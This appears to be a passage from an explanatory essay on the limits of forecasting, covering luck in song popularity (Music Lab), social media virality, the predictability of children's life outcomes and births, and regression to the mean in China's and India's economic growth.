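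So far, funds that use AI do not seem to be herding. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* reports research in which AI-driven hedge funds outperformed others. The average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. But these funds made up only 2.7% of the sample in 2023, and most of them traded liquid assets across many markets. The result may not hold if many investors come to rely on the same few language models.

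## Hit songs and shared links: chance in what becomes popular

Traders who copy one another can push a share price away from the company's value, but the company's profits eventually give them a reason to correct it. Nothing similar corrects the popularity of songs, books and films, and experts are bad at predicting which ones will succeed. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) note that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and that major record labels lose money on an estimated 90% of the artists they sign.

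One explanation is cumulative advantage, in which whatever is ahead gains more because it is ahead, as in the earlier example of two equally good songs. Real songs differ in quality, so a hit may owe its success to quality, luck or both.

### Why one history is not enough

Sales figures can't show how much of a product's success was due to luck. Salganik and Watts imagine telling a Harry Potter fan that the book could easily have flopped, and the fan replying that its sales prove it had what people wanted. But differences in success come partly from differences between products and partly from luck, which would make the same product do well in one run of history and badly in another. We can observe only one history, so we see only the combined effect. Measuring the luck directly requires releasing the same products again to the same kind of public and seeing how much the results change.

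Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, and offered them 48 songs by bands that neither a student-radio DJ nor a music editor recognized. Participants could play as many songs as they liked. They rated each song they played and could then download it for free.

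The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs. It assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Because the worlds also had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of visitors, they were eight runs of the same history. The independent group's downloads served as the measure of a song's quality, or more exactly of its appeal to these visitors when they couldn't see what others had downloaded.

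The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, the worlds listed them with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

### What the download counts did

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two songs' market shares, divided by the average share. It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has the whole market.

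| | Gini, independent group | Gini, eight worlds | Chance that a visitor to a world played its top song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.24 | 0.28–0.42 | about 20% |
| Experiment 2 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.56 | almost 50% |

Seeing the counts made hits bigger and flops smaller in all sixteen worlds. It also made hits harder to predict. A song's unpredictability is the average gap in its market share between each pair of worlds. A song with shares of 2%, 5% and 11% in three worlds has gaps of 3, 6 and 9 points, so its unpredictability is 6 points.

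Some gap would appear even without copying, because no two groups of visitors have exactly the same tastes. With about 1,100 downloads spread over 48 songs, random variation alone produces an average gap of roughly half a point. Salganik and colleagues allowed for this by randomly splitting the independent group in half 1,000 times and comparing the halves. The gaps between worlds were clearly larger than the gaps between halves. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though that increase falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

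Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the averages in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over many histories recovers a song's quality, but a record company cannot do this because it sees only one history.

The counts seem to have worked mainly by drawing attention to popular songs. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A third experiment fits this account. Its 2,930 visitors, who were older and more international, played about twice as many songs each, and success seemed less unpredictable than in experiment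 2. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs are less likely to go unnoticed when people listen to more songs.

They also tested how much market research would help. Forecasting with the independent group's shares cut the total error by 16% in experiment 2 and 38% in experiment 3, compared with guessing that every song would get an equal share. Using a world from one experiment to forecast the other was almost useless, cutting the error by 2% in one direction and raising it by 3% in the other.

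This probably understates how well one market's results can predict another's, because the forecasts used the earlier shares without adjustment. If two markets' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, copying the first market's results gives an R² of zero. Moving each forecast halfway to the average, to allow for regression to the mean, gives 0.25. The songs' average ranks in experiments 2 and 3 had a similar correlation of 0.52, though Salganik and Watts call their comparison "purely suggestive".

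### Starting with a false ranking

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true order of popularity and showed the false counts to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the false order, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a recovery can happen. If enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same. Extending the two-song example shows how long this could take. Suppose some listeners copy a random earlier listener, while the rest choose for themselves and pick the better song 70% of the time. The better song's share always approaches 70% eventually, however badly it starts. If half of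 all listeners copy, the gap halves each time the audience grows fourfold. If nine in ten copy, the audience has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, so a real market may run out of listeners before it corrects itself.

People may also correct some errors more readily than others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a field experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who started each of more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site with a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote. Comments with a false upvote went on to attract more upvotes. Those with a false downvote attracted more upvotes and more downvotes, and the extra upvotes offset the negative votes.

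### Skill and luck on Twitter

Nobody outside a social media company can rerun its history, so Martin and colleagues instead gathered as much information as they could about what people posted and measured how much of the posts' success they could forecast. They divide success into skill and luck, so the best possible R² is 1 − F, where F is the share of the variation in success that remains among equally skilled cases.

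One study used 852 million tweets, posted by 51 million users in February 2015, that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. The researchers tried to forecast how many retweets each tweet would get, using only what was known when it was posted. They fitted models to the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link: its website, subject, topic and past success | below 0.05 |
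| Basic facts about the poster, such as number of followers | close to 0.2 |
| The same, plus the poster's past success | 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset |
| Everything together | about the same |

The subset contains the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. The poster's past success, measured as the average number of retweets for their last 200 tweets, predicted almost as well alone as all the features combined. Information about the poster helped far more than information about the linked content. Even so, an R² of 0.48 reduces the typical error by only 28%.

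### When the forecaster knows everything

To find out how good a forecast could be in principle, Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of 7 million accounts, with follower counts distributed like Twitter's. A product spreads through the network like a disease, and its quality is its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each sharer passes it to. They used the Music Lab design with far more worlds, running 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting accounts and 800 values of R, or 8 billion in all.

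When every product had the same R, at values that match real cascade sizes, a forecaster who knew R and the starting account could reach an R² of 0.93. All of that came from knowing the starting account, since nothing else differed between cascades. When R averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between products, the highest R² the forecaster could reach fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each product's R exactly.

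Martin and colleagues think the reason is that variation produces some highly shareable products, whose reach varies most by chance. A simplified cascade shows why. If each sharer brings in a random number of new sharers that averages R, the cascade's final size averages 1/(1 − R), with a standard deviation of √(R/(1 − R)³). Raising R from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the average from 1.4 to 10 and the standard deviation from 0.9 to 30.

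Small errors in judging quality also greatly reduced predictive accuracy. With R at 0.3, the achievable R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate rose from 20% to 30% of R. All products in this test were equally shareable, so a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the estimates. The drop applies to forecasters who have to rely on them, as publishers and film studios usually do.

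### Forecasts made after the first results

Many reported forecasts of popularity are accurate because they use early results. In the two-song example, no forecast of a song's final share can have an R² above zero before anyone chooses. After m new listeners have chosen, the best possible R² is m/(m + 2), which is 0.8 after eight listeners and 0.98 after 98. The final share is entirely due to chance, but the first few listeners' choices largely determine it. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) describes a rule that picked out the eventual winner early in the Music Lab data with considerable, though not perfect, success. The rule also worked on similar data that had not been used to build it.

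In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much waiting for the first replies improves forecasts of a post's popularity on the social networks Bluesky and Reddit. Their neural network made one forecast from the original post and its context, and others that also used the first replies. The table shows the network's errors converted to the approximate factor by which a typical forecast missed, so 2 means the forecast was about double or half the true number.

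| Community and waiting time | People taking part: post alone | After waiting | Likes or votes: post alone | After waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, 20 minutes | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Reddit AMA, 1 hour | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Reddit Gaming, 1½ hours | 3.7 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Reddit Futurology, 3 hours | 3.9 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

Part of the gain is automatic, because people who have already replied count towards the final total. The later forecasts also leave out discussions that had ended by then. Language models did worse than the specialised network on the Bluesky data at every stage, whether Sahu and colleagues only prompted them, showed them similar past posts or trained them further on the task.

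Such forecasts can help a marketing department move its budget to whatever is becoming popular, but they can't help someone decide what to write or record.

### When only some of the events are visible

Researchers often work from a sample of social media posts. Twitter, for instance, offered feeds of about 10% and 1% of all tweets. Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, calculated what this does to forecasts. They assumed that each event has the same probability p of appearing in the data, independently of the others. Their formulas imply this relation for autocorrelation, here the correlation between one day's count and the next:

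autocorrelation in the sample = true autocorrelation ÷ (1 + (1 − p) × mean / (p × variance))

Suppose a hashtag appears in 100 tweets a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30 and a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.8. In a 10% sample the autocorrelation falls to 0.4, and in a 1% sample to 0.07. A forecast based on the previous day's count would have an R² of 0.64 with full data, 0.16 with the 10% sample and less than 0.01 with the 1% sample. Some of this loss arises because sampling also adds noise to the count being forecast. Using the previous day's 10% sample to forecast the full count would give an R² of 0.32.

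The theory closely matched the results when Abeliuk and colleagues removed events from real records of the 100 most used hashtags in their data and of eight infectious diseases. They also conclude that outside information cannot fully make up for the missing events, but their results on this are mixed. As they removed data, the correlation between cryptocurrency prices and developers' interest in related software fell, but the correlation between flu cases and Google's index of flu searches hardly changed. Sampling does the most harm to small, steady streams of events, whereas flu cases vary so widely that the sampling noise is small by comparison.

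### Is the rest chance?

Martin and colleagues suggest that much of the variation they could not forecast is intrinsic randomness, because adding other features to a model that used the poster's past success barely improved its forecasts. This inference is weaker than it looks, because extra features also fail to help when they repeat information the model already has. In the shop example, ten more thermometers would not improve the owner's forecast, although half the variation in takings has a cause that the owner could find. The features describing content were also coarse. They recorded the website, the subject area and which of 100 topics the content covered, but not whether a headline was funny or a photograph striking. Martin and colleagues accept that better features might be found.

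They offer a second argument from an earlier Twitter model, which explained only about a third of the variation but was almost exactly right on average. They take this as a sign that luck caused at least some of the errors. But the shop owner's forecasts are also right on average, and their errors come from a missing input.

Newer studies report much higher scores. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, forecast reactions to 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands with an R² of 0.82. The brand's name alone gave 0.69, which supports the earlier finding that the poster matters most. But they predicted the logarithm of engagement, so a forecast of half the true number counts as the same error whether that number is 100 or 10,000. Martin and colleagues forecast the number of retweets itself, so a few enormous successes dominate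 their errors. If the furniture study used natural logarithms and engagement follows a bell curve on that scale, an R² of 0.82 corresponds to about 0.52 for engagement itself. That is only slightly higher than the 0.48 for Twitter, and the task was narrower because it covered only one industry's brands.

The best evidence that content predicts popularity comes from *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), a study of images on Reddit. Using only text and image features, its model ranked a random viral cascade above a random ordinary one 96% of the time. Adding data on how the posts spread raised this to 99.5%. But sorting posts into two classes is easier than forecasting how popular each will be, and a high score of this type can hide many false alarms. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025), a model using data from each meme's first 30 minutes scored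 92% on the same measure. Fewer than 5% of the memes went viral, however, and averaged over strict and loose cut-offs, about 43% of those the model flagged did so. The study also found a "content ceiling", with the author's network and the timing of early reactions far more informative than the meme itself.

Other researchers are looking for the missing inputs. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) adds data on what currently has the public's attention, which most earlier models left out. If such data improve forecasts made before posting, some of what looked like luck in 2016 was due to missing data.

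Music Lab remains the strongest evidence that popularity is partly luck, because the same songs had different levels of success with indistinguishable audiences. Salganik and colleagues conclude that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the participants could remove this unpredictability. But the worlds did differ in which individuals arrived and in what order, so someone who knew every visitor's taste and time of arrival could have forecast better, though no record company will ever have that information. No one has yet measured how much of popularity on Twitter and its successors is luck, but a platform could do so by showing the same posts to several random groups of users, with no group able to see another's reactions.

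## Children's life outcomes: what thousands of survey answers leave out

Music Lab measured luck by running the same market eight times. Researchers cannot rerun a child's life, so, as with tweets, they can only measure how much of the variation in outcomes they can forecast from the information they have. Matthew Salganik, who had led the Music Lab experiments, helped organize such a test with hundreds of researchers.

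### The Fragile Families Challenge

The test used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. The study deliberately recruited many unmarried parents. Its staff collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents and, later, teachers and the children. They also visited homes to give vocabulary and reading tests and measure height and weight.

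In early 2017 the age-15 data existed, but outside researchers had not yet seen them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to predict them. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received six age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. A public leaderboard scored the predictions for some of the remaining families. The organizers kept the other families' outcomes secret until the end, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them.

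The 160 teams that submitted valid predictions included many that used machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports the best R² for each outcome: 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four. Even these scores are slightly too high, because the organizers used the same families to pick the best of the 160 entries and to score it. The task was also easier than real forecasting, since participants could learn from other children of the same generation who had already turned 15.

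A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and combining entries barely improved accuracy. The size of an error depended heavily on the family and only weakly on the method.

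That pattern follows partly from arithmetic. If a well-calibrated forecast has an R² of 0.2, children whose grades are two standard deviations below average will, on average, be forecast only 0.4 standard deviations below it. Every competent method will miss those children badly. The pattern is good evidence that the teams did not simply choose the wrong algorithm, but they may all have lacked the same information or had too few families to learn from.

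### What an R² of 0.2 means for one child

Suppose grades, which run from 1 to 4, follow a bell curve with an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7. A forecaster who knows nothing about a child can give a 95% prediction interval of 1.37 points either side of the average. A model with an R² of 0.2 reduces that to 1.23 points. For a child with a forecast of 2.8, the interval runs from about 1.6 to the top of the scale, so it includes both nearly failing and perfect grades. For eviction or job loss, an R² of 0.05 reduces the typical error by less than 3%.

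The same forecast is more informative about groups than about individual children. The tenth of children with the lowest forecasts would have grades averaging about 0.55 points below the overall average. If a school used the model to choose children for tutoring aimed at the weakest tenth, about 29% of those chosen would end up in that tenth, compared with 10% if it chose at random. Being wrong about the other 71% may be acceptable for tutoring, which does little harm to a child who does not need it, but much less so for a decision to remove a child from home. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one, or an expert, before using it for such decisions.

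### Nearly 500 more outcomes

Six outcomes might be an unlucky selection. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often a child eats breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from half of the families (2,121) and reserved the other half for a final check.

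The median R² was 0.03, so the grades and hardship measures in the Challenge were easier to predict than most. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

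These outcomes change slowly, and the study had already measured them or something close to them. For height, the complex methods added little. Predicting it from the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33. Adding height at age nine, relative to other children of that age, raised the R² to 0.62, the same as the best of the thousands of models.

Across all outcomes, the models the procedure chose had a median gain of 0.01 over a single-variable regression. The single-variable regression did better for 31% of outcomes, even though the procedure could have chosen it. With so few families, the model that looks best in one part of the data often does so by luck and then does worse in another.

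Cantrell and colleagues also found that scales combining several questions were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Averaging several answers partly cancels out accidents that affect only one of them. The median was 0.11 for outcomes about only a parent and 0.02 for outcomes about only the child. This may be because adults' lives are more settled, but that explanation cannot be separated in this study from other differences between the two sets of questions.

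### Why the forecasts missed

To look for the causes, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many of the families because the child's grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

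They divide the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences among people who look identical in the data. Forecasts can also have learning error, which is the squared gap between the model's forecast and the true average for those people. Suppose three children gave the same answers to every question and later had grades of 2, 3 and 4. The best forecast for all three is 3, which leaves an irreducible average squared error of 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.5², or 0.25, for a total of 0.92.

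The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error, including events that happened after the survey at age nine. Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had a predicted grade average of 3.06 but an actual average of 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly, her mother had become depressed, and Bella was largely left to look after herself. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted average of 3.15 and an actual average of 1.75. In the term that the survey happened to cover, he was studying in the basement, where he often played video games instead. When his mother found out, she moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

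Other causes existed before age nine, but the survey missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents gave her an address in a better school's area and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could live there. The survey questions did not cover this support, and Lola's grade average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. This did not show that they fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

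Learning error arises because a model has too few examples. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and knew that they mattered only singly or in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 weights from 2,121 children, or about 236 weights per child.

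"More data" can therefore have opposite effects:

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More children | Unchanged | Falls |
| More variables | Falls | May rise |
| More of both | Falls | May rise or fall |
| Better method | Unchanged | Falls |

The interviews show how irreducible error arises, but not how much of the total error it makes up. Estimating that share requires a calculation, such as the limits-to-learning bound, which is an attempt to do this for stock returns. The stories also come from people looking back on results they already knew. Bella's account is convincing, but to learn how much knowing about her father's death would have improved the forecast, researchers would need to compare other bereaved children, some of whom may have kept up their grades. Lundberg and his colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly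 improved the predictions, and the important facts differed from child to child.

### Can anyone know the limit?

Yan and Rahal object to reading such results as evidence that lives are unpredictable. They argue that the removable error comes from poorly measured inputs, a poorly measured outcome, and a model that does not match the true relationship, and that nobody can tell when researchers have eliminated all three. Their example is epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work), which researchers have only recently been able to collect on a large scale. Anyone who estimated the limit of prediction earlier would have counted the effects of those marks as chance.

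The interviews partly support the view that better surveys would make children's outcomes easier to predict. A survey could have asked who helped Lola's family, or given Hennessey a stronger answer to choose from. Charles's grades were low in the one term that was measured, and an average over several years would have been easier to predict. Even Bella's case depends on the date of the last survey, since one at age 14 might have recorded her father's death.

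Much of the disagreement is about words, since Lundberg and his colleagues agree that better measurement would reduce irreducible error. But they expect low predictability to be normal for surveys of this kind, because each new variable also makes learning harder. Yan and Rahal think lives may one day be "trivial to predict", and fear that talk of limits will discourage policies that could prevent harm. They accept, though, that some outcomes may be truly random and that distant events are harder to forecast.

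Yan and Rahal's argument is a good reason not to treat an R² of 0.2 as a permanent limit. But no failed forecast could count against their argument, and if nobody can know the limit, we have no more reason to expect better predictions than to expect further failure. A social worker deciding about a child this year also has only the data available now. The useful evidence comes from attempts to predict better, and Yan and Rahal point to government records and new AI methods as the most promising.

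### Reading lives as sequences

The best-known attempt is life2vec, a neural network of the same general type as modern language models. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues describe it in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They trained it on Danish government records from 2008 to 2015, turning each salary payment or hospital diagnosis into a short "sentence" of codes and putting each person's sentences in date order. The network learned by filling in hidden codes and detecting sequences in the wrong order. They then trained it further to predict which middle-aged people would die within four years of January 2016.

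They contrast their results with those of the Challenge and conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible. The network scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no forecasts and 0 for random ones. That was 11% better than the other methods they tried on the same data.

The 0.41 has to be squared before it can be compared with an R², because an ordinary Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes. The result, about 0.17, is close to the Challenge's score for grades. The conversion is rough, because the researchers adjusted the coefficient for people whose fate was unknown, and because such scores depend on how common deaths are among the people tested.

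The task also differed from the Challenge in almost every other way. The records ran up to the start of the four years being predicted, whereas the Challenge had a six-year gap between the data and the outcomes. The records also included hospital diagnoses, so some of the people who died were already known to be ill, and the network did better for people with more health records. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who had died although the network had placed them among those at low risk. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

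Language models offer a way to do this with fewer people. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people from a German household survey as text and used it to train a language model with 24 billion adjustable weights. The model had already learned from general text that, for example, an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate. Given a life up to some point, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Its lead was much larger when the person's age at the event also had to be right, at 35.3% against 15.0%.

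This is a real improvement, but the task is easier than predicting a particular child's grades six years ahead. The next event is often close, and some events follow almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. The model is also given the information that another event is coming.

### A direct comparison: births in the Netherlands

A fair test of larger datasets would change only the data and keep the outcome and time period the same. A Dutch competition called PreFer came close. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which describes its design, contrasts a "wide" survey, which asks about many subjects, with "long" government registers, which follow the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents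 aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some of the teams also used the registers. The training data covered 987 people with known outcomes in the survey and about 4 million in the registers.

The organizers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

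| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Best model, survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

The scores exaggerate the survey model's lead because births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. They also linked the two sources and tested both models on the same 395 people. The survey model still had clearly smaller errors, with a difference equivalent to about 0.17 in R².

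The survey did well mainly because it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression using only the answers to those questions had an F1 of 0.64, and 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the researchers removed those answers and retrained two of the models, both did much worse. The registers recorded incomes, homes, jobs and relatives in great detail, but they didn't record whether people planned to have children.

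The number of people mattered much less. The register model's F1 was 0.50 when it learned from a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 when it learned from 4 million people, with little gain after the first 100,000. Lundberg and his colleagues use "learning error" for the error that data on more people could remove. The registers had almost eliminated it, but most of the total error remained.

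Two newer AI methods, a version of life2vec and a language model, each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winning combination of decision trees. The language model read "books of life", which Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) produced for *The Book of Life approach* by turning each person's register records into roughly three pages of text. Text can describe changes of home, job and household that are hard to fit into one row of a table. Verhagen and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, with limited evidence so far that it works. Much larger language models or longer books might do better.

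The next table puts the main results on an approximate common scale. For deaths and births, the last column shows the squared correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes. Probability forecasts could score higher.

| Outcome | Source | People used in training | Time ahead | Approximate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | US survey | 2,121 | 6 years | 0.19 |
| Death in middle age | Danish registers | 2.3 million | Within 4 years | 0.17 |
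| Birth of a child | Dutch registers | 4 million | Within 3 years | 0.27 |
| Birth of a child | Dutch survey | 987 | Within 3 years | 0.53 |

The highest score came from the smallest data set, in which adults answered questions about a decision that was largely their own and would take effect soon. Researchers could not have asked the parents of a nine-year-old a similar question about the child's grades at 15. The results therefore support Yan and Rahal's point that the limit depends on what researchers measure, but they don't show that larger data sets overcame the limit found in the Challenge. Combining the two kinds of data also improved the forecasts. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

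Researchers can also roughly estimate how much births depend on chance, because doctors know a good deal about conception. A couple with a 5% chance of conceiving each month has a 25% chance of not conceiving in the first 27 months, and so of having no child within three years. Another couple with the same chances may conceive at once. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's plans were known and fixed, and only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were random. Even with perfect knowledge of people's age, partnership and plans, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

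The best survey model scored 0.76, well below that range. To reach it without losing precision, the model would have to identify at least 83% of the people who had a child, instead of 66%. Over the whole competition, the most precise survey entries improved on this measure by only 8 percentage points.

The estimated ceiling could be too low, because it treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, although genetic or medical data might predict some of them. It could also be too high, because it assumes that couples stay together, agree with each other and never change their minds. Some couples separate or reconsider for reasons that may arise only after the survey, such as a lost job or an illness.

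## National economic growth: forecasting with regression to the mean

Like the teams that tried to predict children's lives, economists who forecast a country's growth have hundreds of variables to choose from, but studies keep contradicting one another about which of them affect growth. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers set most of these variables aside. They forecast a country's growth mainly from its most recent growth rate, using regression to the mean, the rule that Galton's family heights illustrate.

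They were mainly interested in China and India. China's output per person grew by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, and India's by 6.0%. If both countries kept up those rates, they would together add $56 trillion to their yearly output by 2033. If they slowed as much as fast-growing countries usually have, they would add about $14 trillion.

### Growth from one decade to the next

Pritchett and Summers used the Penn World Table, an international data set, to calculate the growth of GDP per person (a country's output divided by its population) in up to 142 countries for each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. They then measured how closely growth in one decade matched growth in another.

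| Decades compared | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.33 |
| One decade between them | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Two decades between them | −0.02 and 0.15 | 0.07 |

Even for neighbouring decades, R² was at most 0.13, so knowing a country's growth over the last decade reduces the typical error in forecasting its growth over the next by less than 7%.

The correlation between countries' growth rates in two different decades falls towards zero as the decades get further apart. If each country had a permanent growth rate, set by its climate or institutions, and luck pushed its actual growth above or below that rate in each decade, the correlation would be the same however far apart the decades were. Pritchett and Summers infer that lasting features of a country affect how rich it is more than how fast it grows.

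### A forecast for a country growing at 10%

Suppose a country has grown by 10% a year for a decade, the world average is 2%, and the correlation between growth in one decade and the next is 0.3. The country was 8 points above the average, and we expect it to keep three-tenths of that lead, or 2.4 points. The forecast for the next decade is therefore 4.4% a year. At that rate the economy would be 54% larger after ten years, compared with 159% larger if it kept growing by 10% a year.

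The answer depends on both inputs:

| Correlation | Average of 1% | Average of 2% | Average of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.8% |

All nine forecasts are far below 10%, so the prediction of a large slowdown is more reliable than any particular figure. With an average of 2%, a forecast of 8% would require a correlation of 0.75, more than twice the highest found between neighbouring decades.

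For their main forecasts, Pritchett and Summers estimated the multiplier at 0.33 from the data and added a term for income, because poorer countries had recently grown faster. They forecast that China would grow 5.0% a year per person from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% a year in the following decade. For India, they forecast 4.2% and then 3.9%.

### China and India since 2013

Official forecasters expected faster growth. In 2012 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, forecast growth per person from 2011 to 2030 of 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India. In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 6.5% for China and 5.1% for India for 2014–18. The table compares these forecasts with World Bank figures, which the American database FRED publishes as *Constant GDP per capita for China* and *Constant GDP per capita for India*.

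| Forecast | Period scored | China: forecast | China: actual | India: forecast | India: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchett and Summers | 2013–23 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Same growth as in 2000–10 | 2013–23 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| OECD | 2011–24 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| IMF | 2013–18 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

Pritchett and Summers's forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too low for both countries. The OECD's forecast has so far been too high, by about as much for China and by much more for India. It would now come true only if growth per person averaged 8.3% a year in China and 10.6% in India from 2024 to 2030. The IMF's forecast was almost exactly right for China but a percentage point too low for India, where Pritchett and Summers had criticized it for allowing almost no regression to the mean.

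The income term also helped. The plain rule, with an average of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, would have given 4.3% for China and 3.2% for India. For India, assuming that growth would continue at 6.0% was more accurate.

The pandemic also brought growth closer to the forecasts. From 2013 to 2019, output per person grew by an average of 6.3% a year in China and 5.6% in India, well above the forecasts. India's output per person then fell by nearly 7% in 2020. The method had no information about a pandemic, so the part of the slowdown that the pandemic caused is weak evidence that the method works.

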